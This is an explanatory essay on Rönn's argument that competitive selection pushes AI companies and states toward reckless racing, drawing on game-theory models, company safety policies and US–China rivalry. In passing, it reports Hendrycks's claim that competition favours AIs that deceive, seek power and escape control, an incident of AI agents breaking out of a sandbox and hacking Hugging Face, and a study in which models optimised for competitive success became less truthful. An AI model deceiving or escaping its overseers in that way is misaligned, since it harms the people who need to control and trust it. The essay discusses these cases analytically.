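# Kristian Rönn on the AI development race as a Darwinian trap

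## The evolutionary argument Rönn brought to AI

Kristian Rönn is a Swedish entrepreneur who argues that something like natural selection acts on the companies and states that build artificial intelligence (AI). In his view, companies that put speed before safety attract customers, money and imitators, while those that hold back lose ground even if their leaders mean well. If he is right, replacing reckless executives with careful ones will not make the AI race safe, because competition will still reward recklessness. His book *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) makes this argument with AI as one of many examples, including climate change and toxic workplaces.

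Rönn told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), that he took up AI in 2008. His first job after graduating, in 2013 and 2014, was at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was then working on his book *Superintelligence*. Newspapers illustrated the topic with pictures of Terminators. Rönn decided that he could not lobby for global rules on something people took for a joke, and he left AI for most of a decade.

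Rönn thought global coordination was a more important problem than climate change itself, and he saw climate policy, which already had momentum, as the place to learn how coordination works. He co-founded Normative, whose software calculates companies' carbon emissions, contributed to accounting standards, and attended UN climate conferences with the Swedish delegation. There he saw nearly every country agree to targets that nobody can enforce, though he thinks the agreements still shifted investment. He returned to AI after ChatGPT came out, because people took the risk more seriously once they could see a clever machine for themselves. He had not expected systems that capable until about 2035.

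### Variation, selection, retention

In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, his online summary of the book, Rönn treats natural selection as an algorithm that can run on molecules, companies, countries or ideas. It requires that the members of a population differ (variation), that the differences affect which of them survive (selection), and that the helpful traits be passed on (retention). For example, brown mice escape predatory birds more often than pale ones, so they leave more young, and brown fur becomes common.

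His social media example follows the same pattern. Platforms differ in how they serve content. When one introduces infinite scroll, or an algorithm that promotes outrage, its users stay longer, and competitors adopt the feature to keep up. The feature becomes standard across the industry, and platforms then compete from that new baseline.

Rönn doesn't address a difference between the two cases. Pale mice die, but the rival platforms survive because their managers look at a competitor's numbers and copy what works. A harmful practice can therefore spread by replacement, when its users outgrow everyone else, or by imitation, when everyone else adopts it. Rönn calls both "selection", but some objections to his argument apply to only one of them.

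Rönn calls a selection pressure that rewards harmful behaviour a Darwinian demon. His examples range from cancer cells, which multiply fast and kill the body they live in, to researchers who massage data because their careers depend on citation counts. The definition is a little loose. In the summary, the behaviour has to be short-sighted, but Rönn told Greenberg only that it is bad for others. Greenberg pointed out that behaviour can harm others without being short-sighted, since a predator harms its prey and may still secure its own descendants' future, and Rönn agreed. The difference matters for AI because a company that endangers only outsiders has no selfish reason to stop, while one that may be destroyed along with everyone else has such a reason if its leaders can see the danger.

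Darwinian angels are the opposite pressures, which reward mutually beneficial cooperation. Rönn credits them with the cooperation of genes in a genome, cells in a body, and people in a society. He doesn't claim that selfishness always wins, and he later borrows a set of rules from biology for when cooperation is advantageous.

Much of this was already known as a multipolar trap, a situation in which each competitor's incentives lead to an outcome that all of them would rather avoid. The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which describes competitors who get ahead on one measure by sacrificing some other value. He named the process after Moloch, the god to whom the ancients supposedly sacrificed children. Rönn lists "multipolar trap" and "Moloch" as other names for his demons and says he wanted a term that points to the evolutionary origin. He later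 said in The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them* that he would now probably use "Moloch", because a talk by the science communicator Liv Boeree had spread that word and he saw no point in using a competing term.

The evolutionary wording does add something, though. In the usual account of a multipolar trap, each player sees what the others may do and chooses to give in. Selection can change an industry even when nobody gives in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cautious firms hold 90% of a market and grow 10% a round, while racing firms hold 10% and grow 20%. After *n* rounds the ratio of the racing firms' market share to the cautious firms' is (10/90) × (1.2/1.1)ⁿ, which reaches 1 when *n* = ln 9 / ln(12/11), or about 25. The racing firms therefore have half the market after about 25 rounds and roughly 90% after 50, even though no firm has changed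 its strategy. By round 25 the cautious firms are nearly eleven times their original size, but their share of the industry has fallen, and with it their influence over how the industry behaves.

The result in this example depends entirely on the ten-point gap in growth. If accidents, lawsuits or nervous customers slow the racers' growth by ten points, the shares stay the same. If the cautious firms start copying the racers, the change comes much sooner than round 25.

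### Why success now can mean extinction later

A trait spreads because of how it affects survival and reproduction now, regardless of its effects a hundred generations later. Rönn says he learned this from simulations he wrote to improve his Python. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he wrote them in his teens, and told Greenberg in 2025 that he had written them fifteen years earlier. His simulated predators and prey carried simple genes for traits such as speed. Faster predators caught more prey and left more offspring, so the predators kept getting faster until they ate the last of the prey and starved.

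Biologists call this evolutionary suicide. Rönn gives the example of cod. Heavy fishing favours small cod because they slip through the nets, but small cod are also less fertile, and on one explanation this helped cause the collapse of the stock. He thinks human societies are on a similar path, because aggressive resource extraction and ever stronger weapons have helped each society compete with its neighbours but now threaten all of them.

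Greenberg objected that groups that destroy themselves also disappear, so over longer periods selection ought to favour groups that do not. Rönn accepts this where some groups survive, but if a mistake kills everyone, selection has nothing left to work on. In *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the second part of his summary, he applies the same reasoning to life as a whole. Life's long survival on Earth may only reflect that nobody is around to study the planets where life wiped itself out.

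The simulations don't support strong conclusions. Rönn calls them a simplified toy, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that predators in real ecosystems rarely kill off all their prey. The simulations show that selection can drive a population to collapse, but not how often it does. They also include no creatures that can foresee the collapse, whereas companies employ people to anticipate such dangers.

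### Is it more than an analogy?

A reader of Rönn's summary on the forum LessWrong objected that evolution is not an optimisation algorithm. Another reader answered that the book the objector had cited does describe selection as an optimising process, and Rönn was happy to say "process" instead, which makes little difference to his argument. A better challenge came from a reader who asked whether he was using evolution "only by analogy", with no causal theory connecting biology to society. The same reader complained that his examples focus on short-term harm, even though selection also explains cooperation, defences against cancer, and why viruses usually spare their hosts.

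Another commenter disputed his claim that defectors eventually crowd out cooperators, citing a paper in which intelligent agents that cooperate with one another can outcompete defectors. Rönn called this a good point and appealed to survivorship bias, arguing that because complex life requires cooperation, any observer will live somewhere cooperation happens to be common. That may explain why we see so much cooperation, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question of whether agents that can reason about each other, as companies presumably can, are able to avoid this outcome when mice are not.

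In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg suggested that a company's line of business or culture might get copied, and asked Rönn whether evolutionary thinking applies to companies literally or only as an analogy. Rönn thought it applies literally. He said the copied unit is a strategy, a piece of culture of the kind Richard Dawkins called a meme. Companies record strategies in internal documents, and countries record them in laws. Pay-per-click advertising is one such strategy, which other companies copied because it made money. Business strategies plausibly meet Greenberg's three requirements: something that gets copied, changes to the copies, and a filter on which copies last.

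They are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian. In a textbook case, offspring inherit from a few parents, variations are mostly small, and nobody directs the process. Their marginal cases include things that grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, such as empires, and the 90/10 market above fits that description. Companies also borrow freely from competitors, which mixes their lines of descent, and their engineers redesign products from scratch with some idea of what will happen.

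Frontier AI companies look marginal on nearly every count. There are only a handful, so a single lawsuit or funding round can outweigh a steady difference in growth, and 25 rounds without such a disturbance are hard to imagine. The companies also plan ahead and copy on purpose, so they could copy a rival's safety practice as readily as its release schedule.

But Rönn's argument doesn't need the textbook case. Evolution needs long lines of faithful copying to build an eye, but the make-up of an industry changes whenever some strategies grow or spread faster than others, and deliberate copying speeds that up. The more serious difficulty for him is that companies can plan. On The Jim Rutt Show, he replied from his own experience as a chief executive that one who passes up revenue may lose the job, because the board answers to investors, who have investors of their own. One chief executive's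 foresight is therefore not enough. Whether it would be enough if everyone in the chain had it is a question for game theory, which usually presents it as a game between two companies.

### Companies, and the AI systems they breed

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, makes a better-known evolutionary argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He applies much the same three conditions to the AI systems themselves. Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law and another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will adopt agents like it. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour AIs that deceive, seek power and escape human control. He argues that careful developers do not solve the problem, because other people's less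 scrupulous AIs outcompete theirs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and describes a "survival of the most addictive", which closely resembles Rönn's example of infinite scroll.

Boudry and Friederich wrote their paper against Hendrycks, and they mainly object that he switches between two meanings of natural selection. Dog breeding also meets the minimal conditions. Breeders who killed aggressive dogs, or kept them from mating, produced meek ones. People likewise decide which AI models to train, release and retire, so Boudry and Friederich argue that today's AI is domesticated and should have the traits its breeders want. Blind selection for selfishness would require AIs that "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous.

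This is a strong answer to Hendrycks, but it mostly doesn't address Rönn's claim, which is about the breeders. Boudry and Friederich say that everything depends on what the breeders want, and that a lethal military AI would count as domesticated. They also grant that market competition can produce results no participant intended. These points are all compatible with Rönn's account, and the last is more or less his thesis.

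Their discussion of markets does apply to Rönn's argument. Aviation grew far safer under fierce competition, and airlines that neglected security suffered for it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, exposed failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its safety standards. Competition favors whatever customers, regulators and courts reward, so Rönn has to show that in AI they reward speed.

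Rönn has a partial answer in his example of self-driving cars. He cites a 2016 study in which most people approved of cars that protect everyone, pedestrians included, but were three times less likely to buy one. Air passengers pay for safety because they are on the plane. The buyer of an AI service bears only a small part of the risk of a catastrophe, so the aviation precedent is weakest for the risks that worry Rönn most. That leaves regulation and liability, but Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators may find AI harder to make safe than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and its workings are so opaque. They insist only that none of this would breed instinctive selfishness into the machines, but Rönn's argument is about companies and doesn't depend on the machines being selfish.

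In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments, and warned that AI may be heading for the second. They also objected to the domestication argument, because downstream users may select for virality or for evading filters, and markets can favour early release over safety. Boudry replied in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette. In his own longer version, he accepts that such selection may do social harm, as tobacco companies did with addictive cigarettes, but attributes the harm to human intentions such as profit-making rather than to blind evolution. That distinction is a fair reply to Müller and colleagues, but it concedes Rönn's point, since a tobacco company competing for smokers is an example of a Darwinian demon.

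The exchange continued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published a commentary by Boudry and a short reply. Boudry answers that reply in *What Does AI Want?*, where he maintains that present AI systems have no drives of their own and only appear to deceive. Commenters on that piece brought up an incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was an alarming loss of control, but it does not settle the argument about evolution because it involved no generations of competing copies.

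One of Boudry's points does count against Rönn. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who finds that successive models score better on tests of alignment (making an AI system reliably do what its designers or users intend) and that the pressure to release new models has also given companies reason to build better alignment tools. But Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 study in which language models optimised for competitive success became less aligned, even under explicit instructions to stay truthful. Both findings could easily be true, because companies fix the problems customers notice, such as unhelpful or embarrassing answers, while customers won over by a misleading model have, almost by definition, not noticed the problem.

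## Why Rönn thinks no AI company can slow down alone

Rönn sees the selection pressure on AI companies as mostly financial. He told Greenberg in the Clearer Thinking interview that a company needs capital and talented staff to win, and that investors and engineers lose interest in one that pauses. Its rivals then overtake it, and the technology arrives anyway. Unilateral restraint, where one company slows down or adds safeguards without assurance that its rivals will do the same, therefore seriously harms that company and may protect nobody.

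Rönn thinks the leaders then talk themselves into racing. They all believe they are the good guys and so ought to win. Less safety testing makes a company more likely to win, so cutting the tests starts to look like the responsible choice. A chief executive who sincerely fears a careless rival may find this reasoning more persuasive than a cynic would, because the cynic doesn't need a justification.

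Rönn therefore blames the incentives more than the people who respond to them. *The Darwinian Trap* opens with Picher, Oklahoma, a mining boom town that was abandoned because toxic waste from the mine was killing its residents. Rönn told The Jim Rutt Show that the mine's executives were not evil and meant no harm, and that the pursuit of profit was enough to cause the disaster. In his summary of the book, he asks readers to stop looking for bad apples and examine the orchard. He doesn't excuse individuals entirely, since he writes only that they should not bear "sole responsibility".

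The claim about talent is weaker than the one about capital. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper that models the race, reports that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading AI companies in 2024 because they thought the companies were putting launch dates ahead of safety. Speed can therefore drive skilled people away, too. Their departure may still make a company faster if the people who stay mind the pace less.

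### Two cases from 2023

Rönn told Greenberg that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed a statement about the existential risk from AI, but that none signed a letter from around the same time proposing a pause. He infers that they see the danger and are still unwilling to stop, because whoever stops loses the race.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to "immediately pause" training anything stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, for at least six months. Fortune (2023) listed Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, among the signatories. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers among the early signatories but nobody from OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk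 of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Mostaque.

Rönn's contrast therefore holds for the three companies he names, though at least one chief executive signed both texts. Musk is a better example for him than any he gives. Musk called for a pause and founded a competing company, xAI, in the same year. He apparently wanted everyone to stop but did not want to stay out while they continued. (A less charitable reading is that a pause would have helped him catch up.)

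The statement also commits its signatories to nothing, while the letter proposes a pause that is "public and verifiable" and includes "all key actors", with a government moratorium if the companies cannot arrange one quickly. Nobody who signed the letter was therefore promising to stop alone. Fear of losing capital and talent explains why a chief executive would refuse to pause alone, but no company would have fallen behind in a pause that bound every competitor. The three leaders who did not sign may have doubted that their rivals would comply, or they may simply have wanted to carry on.

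Rönn's other case is the crisis at OpenAI that November, from which he concludes that money wins in the end. The board, which was supposed to safeguard the company's mission of benefiting humanity, dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him to be candid. Rönn says Altman went to Microsoft, where the money was, and warned that he would take the best employees with him unless the board let him stay. Fortune (2024) puts Microsoft's investment at $13 billion and says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and according to Good Morning America he was chief executive of OpenAI again four days after his removal.

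OpenAI gives a different account of the cause. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for a committee of the company's board, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop (2024) reported that OpenAI published this summary but not the report itself, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the findings.

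If the summary is accurate, the board was not trying to slow anything down, so the affair is not evidence that investors punish caution. It does show that a board's formal powers give it little control when the staff may leave together and a rich partner is ready to hire them. A board that voted to slow down would face the same threat.

### When racing pays

Rönn illustrates the trap with a fishery. Each fleet earns more by exceeding its quota, whatever the others do, so they all overfish and the stock collapses. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium is inefficient because every fleet would be better off if they all kept to their quotas.

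Whether AI companies are in the same position depends on how dangerous racing is. In this invented example, two companies can each be cautious or race, and a catastrophe would lower each company's payoff by 10. The table shows the payoffs before and after subtracting the expected loss from a catastrophe, with company A's listed first.

| | No risk | 5% risk if anyone races | 20% risk with one racer, 25% with two |
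|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A races, B is cautious | 4, 1 | 3.5, 0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

At a 5% risk, a company always does better by racing. It gets 3.5 by racing and 3 by holding back if its rival is cautious, and 1.5 by racing and 0.5 by holding back if its rival races. So both race, as in Rönn's fishery example, and each gets half of what it would have got if both had been cautious.

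At the higher risk, a company with a cautious rival gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so mutual caution is now a Nash equilibrium. Mutual racing is still one too, because a company that stops alone gets −1 instead of −0.5. The outcome depends on trust, because with these numbers a company should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. If a second racer raised the risk above 30%, holding back would be better even against a rival certain to race.

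Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, made this kind of objection in Time in 2023. She argued that one side can win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing is the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them decides to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and that he would be more careful than Bob. Grace wrote that the right move depends on factors such as how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when others speed up. People can also talk to each other, make commitments and check that others keep them.

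Grace (2026) restated the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* for readers who replied that the companies are obviously racing. Cities could also race to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, but that wouldn't make it a good idea to bring one in.

Grace's objection does not remove the pressure to race that Rönn describes. Selection depends on what investors and recruits reward now, so if they reward speed, racing can spread even when it is a mistake for the racers themselves. But the objection does remove part of the justification for racing. Rönn writes that people in these traps often find that harming others is "the only rational option", and at the higher risk in the table that is true only of a company that distrusts its rival.

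Economists have since studied the same question with more elaborate models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They find that racing is the only equilibrium when disaster is unlikely, racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate risk, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high risk. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that at high risk, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When firms can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to quit.

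*Strategic Preemption* reaches the opposite conclusion, that companies race however large the catastrophe would be, because the shared loss cancels out of their decisions. The table gives a similar result if one racer creates as much risk as two. A company whose rival is racing then faces the same expected loss whatever it does, so it may as well race. But this assumes the rival will race regardless, which Grace disputes.

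*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model from the institute where Rönn worked. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with probability *s*. The teams have a degree of enmity *e*, which is 0 if they don't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

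Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *n* teams, the cut also adds a risk of *ε*/*n* that the team causes a disaster in a race it would have won anyway. Teams therefore choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), where the gain and loss balance, or full safety if that exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take no risks.

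Enmity has much the same effect here as the "good guys" story does in Rönn's account. A team that dreads its rivals' success will accept more risk to prevent it, even if its own intentions are good.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if two teams at full enmity learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hiding progress makes pacing harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, whereas the teams in the earlier model choose only once. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so the newer result seems more relevant to them.

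None of these results quantifies what one company's restraint would achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals partly slow down, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

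These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project and sets the strength of the competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed. The model still supports Rönn's view that acting alone achieves much less than acting together, but it suggests that acting alone may achieve something.

### What the companies did next

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it applies to dangerous capabilities. The new version allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little risk. Similarly, in the table,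 the second racer raises the risk only from 20% to 25%.

Such clauses look like Rönn's argument written into company policy, but they are not necessarily a bad sign. At the higher risk in the table, it is sensible for a company to be careful as long as its rival is. This strategy can sustain mutual caution if each company can see what the other is doing. If they can't, a rumour about a rival may be enough to end that caution.

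In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Five months earlier, Rönn had called almost the same reasoning a rationalisation, though it may also be correct. According to Semafor's summary, Amodei had written in January that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, so Anthropic has autocracies to worry about as well as other developers.

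Anthropic did hold back a new model that April, giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others gained the same hacking ability. Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

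So one company did restrain itself for about two months, though it only limited the model's release and did not pause development. It could probably do this because it was ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, too, the leader waits while the follower always races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a race game turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. In that game the unsafe choice brings a larger reward in every round, and mutual safety becomes the better course only once the accumulated risk can exceed about 13%.

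A cautious reputation did not drive customers away, either. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). This is evidence against the simplest version of Rönn's claim, that the market punishes any company that takes safety seriously. It doesn't test his actual claim, which is about a company that pauses, because Anthropic kept building leading models throughout. The company has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which would make slowing down much harder than it would have been in 2023.

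The companies' leaders have begun to ask for rules that bind everyone. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with technical testing of frontier models. In September he argued for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. These statements would make sense if the leaders now think they are playing the higher-risk game, where each would slow down if the others did. But expressing support requires little of them, as it did in 2023, and Gan notes that the White House accord their companies signed in September sets no limit on speed.

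On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's February decision. The center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

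Rönn's account explains the conduct that Anthropic's critics object to. Blaming Anthropic can still help change the incentives to race, although his account makes it look rather pointless because another company in its place would presumably do the same. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and racing becomes more expensive if even a few investors or engineers take such criticism seriously.

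## How competition between states could end in catastrophe

A company that slows down risks losing its investors, but a state risks losing a war, and no government stands above it to punish a rival that cheats. In his summary of the book, Rönn concludes that arms races become inevitable at some point and that "a nation-state cannot simply choose to opt out". The show notes for his interview on Keen On America connect this to "offensive realism", a theory of international relations in which states seek power because they can't be sure what other states intend. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt added, and Rönn agreed, that military strength depends on economic strength, so a state can't easily leave the economic competition either.

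Some states have opted out of arms races, though. Sweden worked on nuclear weapons after the Second World War but abandoned the effort in the 1960s. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which later signed a treaty banning them but secretly expanded its programme. Rönn would predict such cheating, but it did the United States little harm because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Whether a state can safely drop out of a race over AI therefore depends on how much it would lose by coming second.

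### The Manhattan Project comparison

Rönn's main historical example is the atomic bomb. He writes that the scientists at Los Alamos felt they could not refuse to build it because they believed they were racing Germany. Many of them did believe this, but Germany was hardly in the race. Its army concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the work continued on a laboratory scale, with roughly a thousandth of the American budget. The last German experimental reactor, built in 1945, never sustained a chain reaction.

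Historians disagree about the reasons. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), sees the army's decision as a sensible judgement of what a wartime economy could spare. Thomas Powers argues in *Heisenberg's War* (1993) that the physicist Werner Heisenberg quietly discouraged the project, a claim most specialists doubt. Neither thinks Germany came close to a bomb.

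By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found German papers showing that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

The secrecy also helped to create a real competitor. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway describes how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flerov inferred that they were working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one. Rönn uses the Manhattan Project to show that a race leaves its participants no choice, but it is at least as good an example of how a mistaken belief about one country can start a race with another.

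### Are the United States and China racing?

In 2024 Rönn wrote that the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was following the same pattern, with the United States and China on opposing sides. Many Americans in government and industry describe it that way too. That year a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks.

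The AI companies have promoted this story for years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead.

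In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In the headline of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he writes that the companies racing to AGI are American.

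He bases his case partly on Chinese government documents. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Chinese planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI.

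A government with a secret project might publish the same documents, so money and computing power are better evidence. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, less than a sixth of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be odd during a race.

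On this evidence, Rönn's description of two states racing to build superintelligence was wrong in 2024, or at least premature. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, as the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said. But the race he describes between companies is much better documented than the one between states.

The Chinese position may be changing. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential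 risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay weakens the argument that Beijing sees AI as just another technology like electricity. A party that takes superintelligence seriously might want to reach it first, or it might want an agreement that nobody builds it. The essay is about global governance, which suggests an interest in agreement, but a journal article doesn't commit the government to either course.

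American talk of a race could influence that choice. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published a plan announcing a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Rönn's talk of inevitability can also weaken the case for rules. He wants it to persuade governments that they need global rules, but the lobbyists in California used almost the same claim to argue against local ones.

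### What winning would require

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but still want the United States to compete in it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before the United States won the race or refuse its terms afterwards. He also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

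In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. People want to race because they expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack first, and the system would be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control.

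An attack is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and they find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over data centres. They worry more about a crisis in which one side can see that the other's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, would be especially dangerous then.

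If superintelligence gives whoever builds it a permanent advantage, opting out of the race or coming second could be disastrous for a state, but so could trying to come first. As in the two-company game when the risk is high, each side should hold back if it trusts the other to do so. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials would still accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was worse. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

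Britain has proposed one way for states to hold back together. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible forum because it includes both the United States and China. But none of those four items limits how fast anyone may develop AI, and so far the compact is only a British proposal.

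### Many weapons races at once

Rönn told Greenberg in the Clearer Thinking interview that AI is a "meta technology". Human intelligence produced every earlier technology, and its limits also limited how dangerous those technologies could be. An AI that is better than people at research could speed up work in every field, and Rönn expects states to turn many of the results into weapons. His fear doesn't depend on anyone reaching superintelligence first. Greenberg asked whether electricity and the internet were also meta technologies. Rönn answered that those tools made labour and communication more efficient, while intelligence helps an agent achieve whatever goal it has.

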